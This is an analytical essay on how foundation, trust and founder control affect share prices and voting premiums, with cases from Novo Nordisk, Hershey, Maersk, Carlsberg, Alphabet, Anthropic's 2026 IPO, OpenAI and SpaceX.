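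Distance from management may make a foundation's board behave like an outside owner. A board that doesn't manage the company sees it mainly through its results and has less reason to defend earlier management decisions. Poor performance may also reduce that distance, since a foundation is more likely to step in when its company is in trouble.

After a dispute between the boards of the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Novo Nordisk in 2025, the foundation made its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, the chair of the company. Majken Schultz, who chairs the Carlsberg Foundation, told Kongskov (2026), in *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*, that the case had confirmed her foundation's decision to go in the opposite direction. Kasper Meisner Nielsen, a finance professor at Copenhagen Business School, told Kongskov that the case could damage international investors' view of listed companies owned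 by Danish foundations.

If Nielsen is right, the shares of several companies could fall without any change in their voting premiums. Novo Nordisk has no observable premium because the foundation's investment company owns all the high-vote shares, which don't trade.

### Hershey's attempted sale

Hershey offers a rare chance to see how investors value the same company with and without a trust in control. In 2002 the Milton Hershey School Trust held about 31% of the company's shares and 77% of the votes. Hershey stock made up more than half of the trust's assets, and the trustees wanted to diversify. On July 25, news broke that they planned to sell control.

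The share price then jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, Klick and Sitkoff (2008) used an event study to separate the effect of the news from other price movements. This method estimates how a share normally moves with the market and treats the rest of the change as an abnormal return, which in this case was more than 25%.

Residents and employees feared that a buyer would close factories in the town of Hershey. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, asked the local court that supervises trusts to stop the sale and obtained a preliminary injunction in September. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley had offered $12.5 billion for the company, or about $89 a share. On September 17 the trustees called off the sale, although seven of the 17 still favored accepting Wrigley's offer. The share price dropped to $65.00, for an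 abnormal return of nearly −12%. Ten trustees later lost their seats, and the state passed a law that made it harder for the trust to sell control.

Klick and Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth. The trust, which held a 31% stake, lost about $850 million of this. The school's endowment therefore bore much of the cost of keeping control, even though the attorney general's role was to protect the charity.

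The first-day jump gives a rough upper estimate of the governance discount. If Hershey was worth $78.30 without the trust's control, the old price of $62.50 was 20% too low. With a required return of 10%, the effective cost of equity would have been 10% / 0.80, or 12.5%.

This estimate is probably too high. Share prices also jump when an ordinary company receives a takeover offer, because the buyer expects to save money or sell more by combining the two businesses. Wrigley might have paid well over the market price even if every Hershey share had carried one vote. The proper comparison is with a Hershey that anyone could have bid for at any time, because its share price would already have included some chance of an offer.

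Suppose investors had given such a company a 25% chance of an $89 offer in the near future and valued it at $62.50 otherwise. Its price would have been:

0.25 × 89 + 0.75 × 62.50 = $69.13

The actual price was 9.6% below that, so the governance discount from the missing chance of a takeover alone would be about 10%. The calculation assumes that Hershey was otherwise run as well as it would have been under ordinary owners. If the trust also made the company less profitable, Hershey without the trust would have been worth more than $62.50 even with no offer, and the discount would be larger.

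The price after the cancellation supports the same conclusion but doesn't establish the size of the effect. At $65.00, the shares were still worth slightly more than before the announcement. Investors may have thought that a sale had become more likely in the long run, or that the episode would push managers to do better. Those expectations were tested again in 2016, when Hershey turned down a $23 billion offer from the snack company Mondelez, which gave up after the trust objected.

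Hershey's high-vote Class B shares don't trade, so their voting premium in 2002 can only be estimated roughly. Each Class B share has ten votes and converts into one ordinary share, so it should not sell for less than an ordinary share. Before the announcement, the trust's majority would have kept the premium close to zero. If investors expected a buyer to pay the same price for every share, the premium would also have been close to zero on the days the price jumped and fell, with both classes rising by about 25% and then falling by about 12%.

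Even a typical American voting premium of 5% would have been only about $3 on a $62.50 share, a fifth of the $15.80 rise.

### Price gaps at Maersk and Carlsberg

In Denmark, both share classes of some foundation-controlled companies trade on the stock exchange. Maersk's A shares have two votes each and its B shares have none. Carlsberg's A shares have 20 votes each and its B shares have two. In each company, a foundation holds the majority of the votes, directly or through a holding company, so no one can gain control by buying A shares on the exchange.

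Although foundations control both companies, Maersk's voting shares have often traded slightly below its non-voting shares, while Carlsberg's high-vote shares have at times traded well above its low-vote shares. If the price gap measured the cost of foundation control, that cost would seem to be negative at Maersk and large at Carlsberg.

Thin trading is a more likely explanation. The Carlsberg Foundation owns most of the brewer's A shares, so few of them trade and a small order can move the price a lot. Suppose one buyer pushes the A share to 110 while the B share trades at 100. With a voting ratio of ten to one, the adjusted voting premium would be 10 / (100 − 0.1 × 110), or 11.2%, although nothing about the company or its control had changed. At other times thin trading may lower the price of the A share, as Neumann argued for his Danish sample.

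The size of such a gap therefore reveals little about the foundation, but a sudden change can be informative if trading conditions stay the same. Suppose investors come to see a 5% chance that a foundation will sell, and expect the buyer to pay 40% more for high-vote shares than for low-vote shares. The premium should rise by about 0.05 × 40% = 2 percentage points. If the law or the charter entitles both classes to the same offer, investors' hopes of a sale will affect only the price of the whole company, not the premium.

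## Share prices and control at AI developers

Alphabet, which develops the Gemini models, is the only frontier AI developer whose voting and non-voting shares both trade on an exchange. Anthropic sold both kinds in November 2026, at the same price. Founders hold a majority of the general vote at both companies, so these cases are not direct evidence that investors in AI companies care little about votes.

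### Alphabet's voting and non-voting shares

In April 2014 Google (now Alphabet) gave its shareholders one new Class C share for every share they owned. This worked like a two-for-one stock split, except that the new shares had no votes. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, controlled the company through Class B shares with ten votes each. Google paid employees and bought other companies with stock, and it could now use Class C shares for these purposes without the small reduction in the founders' majority that each new voting share caused.

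Google shareholders sued in Delaware, arguing that the founders were getting lasting control without paying for it. Under the settlement, the company had to compensate Class C holders if their shares traded at an average discount of 1% or more to the voting Class A shares in the first year.

| Average Class C discount | Part of the price gap that Google had to pay |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | None |
| 1% to 2% | 20% |
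| 2% to 3% | 40% |
| 3% to 4% | 60% |
| 4% to 5% | 80% |
| 5% or more | All of it, up to a gap of 5% |

In spring 2015, Google paid $522 million, almost all of it in new Class C shares. With about 340 million Class C shares outstanding, that was roughly $1.50 a share, which at the 20% rate implies an average gap of about $7.70, or 1.4% of the share price. The promise of compensation may have supported the Class C price during that year. By July 17, 2015, when no more compensation was due, the gap had reached 4.0%.

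| Date | Class A price | Class C price | Voting premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2014 | $530.66 | $526.40 | 0.8% |
| July 17, 2015 | $699.62 | $672.93 | 4.0% |
| End of 2016 | $792.45 | $771.82 | 2.7% |
| End of 2019 | $1,339.39 | $1,337.02 | 0.2% |
| June 30, 2021 | $2,441.79 | $2,506.32 | −2.6% |
| End of 2022 | $88.23 | $88.73 | −0.6% |
| End of 2024 | $189.30 | $190.44 | −0.6% |

Alphabet's share prices fell between 2021 and 2022 partly because the company split each share into twenty. The voting premium had shrunk to almost nothing by 2019 and has often been negative since.

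Share repurchases probably explain the largest negative gap. Until July 2021, Alphabet bought back only its nonvoting Class C shares, which gave that class a large and regular buyer. The board then allowed purchases of both classes, and the gap closed by the end of the year. Investors' views about voting had not changed in those six months, so a premium that moved by more than two percentage points because of a repurchase policy is a poor measure of what a vote is worth.

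Class A votes have little influence because Page and Brin still hold a narrow majority of all Alphabet votes. A bidder can't acquire the founders' voting power by buying their ten-vote Class B shares, because those shares generally convert to Class A when sold. Class A votes would start to matter if the founders sold or gave away enough stock to lose their majority, and a small premium for that distant possibility is about what the control-contest theory predicts.

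The price gap between the share classes also can't show whether founder control lowered the price of all Alphabet shares. Google announced the plan in April 2012, and its shares fell by about 4% the next day. That fall would be a better measure of a loss shared by all the classes than any later gap between them, but Google published its quarterly results at the same time, and these may have affected the price. The founders already controlled the company, so the only news about control was that they would keep it for longer.

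### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last version of its prospectus before it set a price, describes five classes of common stock. The general vote in the table covers matters that shareholders decide together, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose.

| Class | Holders | Voting rights | Cash-flow rights |
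|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote a share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
| N | Mostly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
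| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Anthropic has two controllers, the trust and the founders. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. The founders' single share decides the general vote by itself, no matter how many Class A shares the company sells.

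The founders' power has two limits. Lichtenberg reports that if most of them can't agree on how to vote their share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, so the Class A holders decide the question. The founders' share also disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven still at the company. Class A holders could then elect three directors, but not a majority of the board, because the trust's share doesn't expire.

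The trust's power may also be limited. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as their share lasts, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. If this is right, Anthropic's stock price reflects what investors expect from the founders at least as much as what they expect from the trustees.

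Unlike the trust, the founders own a lot of stock. At the time of the first public filing, each of the seven had about 240 million Class A shares, which together come to about 12% of the shares outstanding after the offering. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Once they have done so, they will own about 2.5% of the company and still have more than half of the general vote, so the wedge between their votes and their equity will grow from at least 38 percentage points to nearly 48. In the American studies of company value, valuations fell as the wedge grew. The founders in those studies usually sold their shares for their own benefit, however, and founders who plan to give theirs to charity may still want the price to be high until they do.

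### Why both classes sold for $83

The public offering was for 980 million Class A shares at $83 each. When it set the price, Anthropic (2026) announced that 956.35 million of them were new and that existing shareholders were selling the other 23.65 million. The banks underwriting the sale had an option to buy another 147 million new shares, and Anthropic (2026) confirmed two days later that they had used it in full. In total, Anthropic itself sold 1.103 billion voting shares.

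Anthropic also sold non-voting shares in a private sale, at the same price as its voting shares. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* gives the amount as 313.25 million Class N shares for $26.0 billion. The voting premium was zero on the largest sale of new stock by any AI company.

It is hard to draw conclusions from the zero gap between Class A and Class N prices, first because the market never priced the Class N shares. The buyers agreed to pay whatever Class A investors paid. Google, for instance, used an existing option to buy Class N stock at the IPO price. The gap would still have been zero if the public offering had priced at $60 or $110.

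Class N shares carried no vote, and because they were sold privately, American securities law restricted how soon buyers could resell them. Anyone who bought Class A shares in the IPO could sell them the next morning. Investors who negotiate a price for restricted stock usually ask for a discount, but the Class N buyers got none. This suggests that nobody was weighing the two classes' rights against each other.

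Class N shares also lack votes only temporarily. They generally become Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated outsider, while Alphabet's Class C shares stay non-voting forever. A Class N holder who plans to sell in three years can therefore expect to receive the full Class A price. If votes were worth 0.1% of the share price a year, that holder would give up 0.3%, or 25 cents on an $83 share. Because the shares convert when sold, outsiders will not normally trade Class N shares among themselves, so Anthropic is unlikely to develop a daily price gap like Alphabet's.

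Who bought the shares matters even more. The buyers were Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Zinner notes that five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. AMD had already agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as it delivered its chips, and its $2.5 billion purchase counted toward that commitment. Google bought about $10 billion, which reduced the financing Anthropic could later request from it by the same amount.

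Investors that also supply an AI developer can overpay slightly for its shares and still come out ahead. If a supplier buys $1 billion of stock that is worth 1% less to it because it has no votes, it loses $10 million. At a profit of 20 cents per dollar of sales, an extra $50 million of orders would make up for that loss, and Anthropic has committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of computing. A large technology company may even prefer non-voting stock, because American law requires companies to notify the antitrust authorities before large purchases of voting shares but not of non-voting ones.

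Anthropic's votes would probably sell for very little, even between unconnected investors. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders. If investors saw a 10% chance that the founders' share would lapse or deadlock at an important moment, and thought a vote would then be worth 2% of the share price, today's premium should be 0.2%, or 17 cents a share.

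A large cost to shareholders can leave the price gap between Class A and Class N shares unchanged. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic has given its Public Benefit Fund 846.8 million non-voting shares, roughly a twentieth of the company. If the fund gives all of them away, the other shareholders' claim on the profits will be about 5% smaller than it would have been without the fund. Class A and Class N holders bear that loss equally. It is less clear whether the loss is a cost of unusual control, since a company under one share, one vote can also make gifts, and generosity may help Anthropic recruit staff or win customers. But ordinary shareholders have seldom, if ever, approved a gift worth about $70 billion at the offering price.

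### The offering price and trading since

The IPO price applied to both share classes, so it might contain a governance discount. At first sight, the strong demand suggests otherwise. Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but sold 980 million at $83, 12% above the middle of the range. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the offering passed SpaceX's as the largest ever.

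The price range was the banks' estimate of what investors would pay for Anthropic as it was, with its trust and its founders' share, so a price above the range means the banks underestimated demand. That price doesn't show what investors would have paid for the same company with equal votes, which might have been $83, $90 or, if they value the trust, less than $83.

Investors knew about the structure from the prospectus, which calls it novel and warns that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of others it affects. The prospectus also states that Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, a status that exempts companies from some requirements for independent directors. According to final prospectus figures cited by Bercea, investors who paid $83 a share got $9.70 in tangible assets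 after debts. The other 88% of the price was for future profits, which depend on decisions that Class A holders can't make.

One of the filing's risk factors describes how Anthropic's principles could cost it money. Early in 2026 the US Department of War suggested it could use emergency powers to make Anthropic drop its limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the department also designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal court ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation. Any lost government revenue would reduce the value of every share class, but trust control would not necessarily be the cause, because founders with ordinary high-vote shares might have set the same limits.

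Commentators disagreed about how much profit the structure would lead Anthropic to give up. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) focuses on who can refuse when commercial pressure conflicts with the company's mission. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that the company won't slow its frontier work unless the rest of the industry does too. He also sees the trust more as a competent governance body than as a safety body. Investors who share his view would expect the trust to cost them little, for reasons unrelated to the price of votes.

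Trading since the IPO has been too volatile to settle the matter. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares first traded at $111.50 on November 19 and closed that day at just over $97. The 17% gain over the IPO price was about half the average first-day gain that Ritter found for technology companies with several share classes. On paper, Anthropic could have raised about $20 billion more by selling all its new shares at $97.

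The $83 IPO price soon looked favorable to Anthropic rather than too low. The shares closed at $88.91 on their second day, but on November 24 they fell below $83 before the market opened. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) called this a striking reversal. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, reported a low of $75.61 that day and a close of $81.91. One analyst described the fall as "the real price discovery", but Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, found that analysts at Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush remained positive.

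Anthropic's shares recovered just as quickly. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that they hit a low of $73.85 in the last full week of November, then rose 15.9% on November 30 to close above $100 for the first time. On December 3 they reached $123.18 during the day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). They closed that day up 8.3% at another record, according to *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026) in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻.

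The price rose by two thirds in less than two weeks, from its low to its December high, while the charter, the trust and the founders' share stayed the same. No one could tell from the chart whether the price included a governance discount of 10% during that period.

The changing supply of tradable shares also makes it harder to link price movements to the voting structure. Most existing shareholders agreed to lock-ups, which bar them from selling for a period after the IPO. In the first weeks, investors could trade only the 1.127 billion shares sold in the offering and up to 315 million held by employees and some others, together about 11% of the company. Up to 303 million more shares become free to trade on December 15, up to another 303 million on January 5, and up to 1.7 billion after the annual results. If the price falls on those dates, the extra supply will be a more obvious cause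 than the voting structure.

### What a 10% discount would have cost

The dilution rule gives the cost of a hypothetical governance discount at Anthropic, since nobody can observe the actual one. Anthropic sold 1.103 billion Class A and 313 million Class N shares, 1.417 billion in all, at $83 each, raising about $117.6 billion before fees. Suppose the way the company is controlled made that price 10% lower than it would otherwise have been. Without the discount, the shares would have sold for $92.22, and Anthropic could have raised the same money by selling 1.275 billion of them. The discount would therefore have led it to issue about 142 million extra shares, worth $11.8 billion at the offering price.

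The fraction of the company this represents depends on how its shares are counted. The final prospectus listed 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the two sales, or 13.37 billion with the underwriters' extra shares. The fully diluted count, which adds employees' stock options, promised stock awards and other commitments to issue shares, is about 18.14 billion.

| Share count | Total | 142 million extra shares as a percentage |
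|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | 13.37 billion | 1.1% |
| Fully diluted | 18.14 billion | 0.8% |

At the 20% discount that Bennedsen and Nielsen estimated for European companies, the figure would be 283 million shares, or 1.6% of the fully diluted total. If investors instead value Anthropic 5% more because of its structure, it issued about 71 million fewer shares than it otherwise would have.

These percentages are small because Anthropic sold only about a tenth of itself, and they measure only part of the loss to existing shareholders. If control reduces the payouts on every share by 10%, existing shareholders lose 10% on the shares they already own, whether or not the company sells more. Issuing the extra 142 million shares makes them bear the loss on the new investors' shares too, because the new investors paid a lower price that made up for the lower payouts.

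Every further sale repeats this second cost. In each offering, existing shareholders lose the discount multiplied by the fraction of the enlarged company that is sold. In November the discount was 10% and the fraction sold was 10.6%, so their stake was about 1.1% smaller than it would otherwise have been. If Anthropic held five offerings of the same relative size, all at a 10% discount, those who held shares before the first would end up with 57.1% of the company, about 5% less than the 60.2% they would have kept without the discount.

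Stock awards have the same effect without a public offering. A company that promises its employees $20 billion in shares has to issue 241 million shares at $83 each, but only 217 million at $92.22. Anthropic's fully diluted share count already exceeds its outstanding shares by almost five billion, partly because of such promises.

It is unclear whether Anthropic will need many more offerings. Bercea puts its committed spending at about $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, and its cash and short-term investments at $131.65 billion in June, before the IPO. Only $70.7 billion of the commitments fall due in the twelve months after September, so the company can wait for a good price. Mowshowitz points out that its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026, although he expects it to need still more computing. If revenue grows fast enough to cover the commitments, the discount will matter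 to the company mainly through stock awards. Otherwise, the discount at each future sale, which could be larger or smaller than the one in November 2026, will matter much more than that one.

### OpenAI and SpaceX

Comparing Anthropic with a company that has the same products, growth and risks but equal votes would isolate the effect of a trust. The nearest candidates, OpenAI and SpaceX, differ from Anthropic in too many other ways, and neither has equal votes.

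A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. After a reorganization in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation could appoint and remove all the directors of the business, and it owned about 26% of the stock. The foundation would bear about a quarter of any loss that the business accepted for its mission, whereas Anthropic's trust would bear none. OpenAI's foundation is also much less separate from its company than Anthropic's trust is, because nearly the same people sat on both OpenAI boards after the reorganization. Among Danish foundation-owned companies, those that were more separate from their foundations performed better.

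OpenAI has no public share price yet. It said in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for an IPO and that the offering might be a while away. Stan reported in November that the company planned to go public in 2027. Until it does, its valuations come from private deals, in which the parties negotiate over much more than the price of an ordinary share and buyers often get protections that public shareholders don't.

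OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power against investors' wishes on November 17, 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Stokel-Walker recounts how employees revolted and investors applied pressure until Altman returned four days later, after which most of the directors who had removed him left. A sale of employees' shares, discussed before the firing at a valuation of about $86 billion, went ahead in early 2024 at more than $80 billion. Nonprofit control evidently did not deter the buyers, but they bought after the board had lost, so they may have concluded that it couldn't use its formal powers when enough money was at stake.

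Altman said during the week of Anthropic's IPO that demand for AI shares far exceeded the supply. If so, AI companies can set their own terms for now, and investors who dislike those terms have few other ways to own the business. A control structure that doesn't reduce an issuer's share price in such a market could do so once investors have more choice.

SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company that became an AI developer when it acquired Elon Musk's xAI in early 2026, has a public share price. It went public that June, raising $75.0 billion at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Musk controls the company through high-vote shares and, unlike Anthropic's trust, also owns a large part of its stock. By the same rule, a 10% governance discount would have cost SpaceX's earlier shareholders only about 0.4% of their stake, because it sold just 4% of its stock.

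Comparing the valuations of SpaceX and Anthropic would mix the effect of control with many other influences. SpaceX earns money from launches and satellite internet, and Musk's reputation affects its share price separately from any control its charter gives him. SpaceX listed five months before Anthropic, which debuted on a day when American share indexes were at seven-month lows. Anthropic has also agreed to pay a SpaceX subsidiary up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity, so news that improves Anthropic's prospects can raise SpaceX's share price too.

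A change within one company would be more informative than a comparison between these three, because investors would be pricing the same business before and after. If Anthropic's founders' share lapsed unexpectedly, or if its trust gained or lost the right to elect a director, the change in the Class A price that day, adjusted for the wider market, would measure how investors valued the event.
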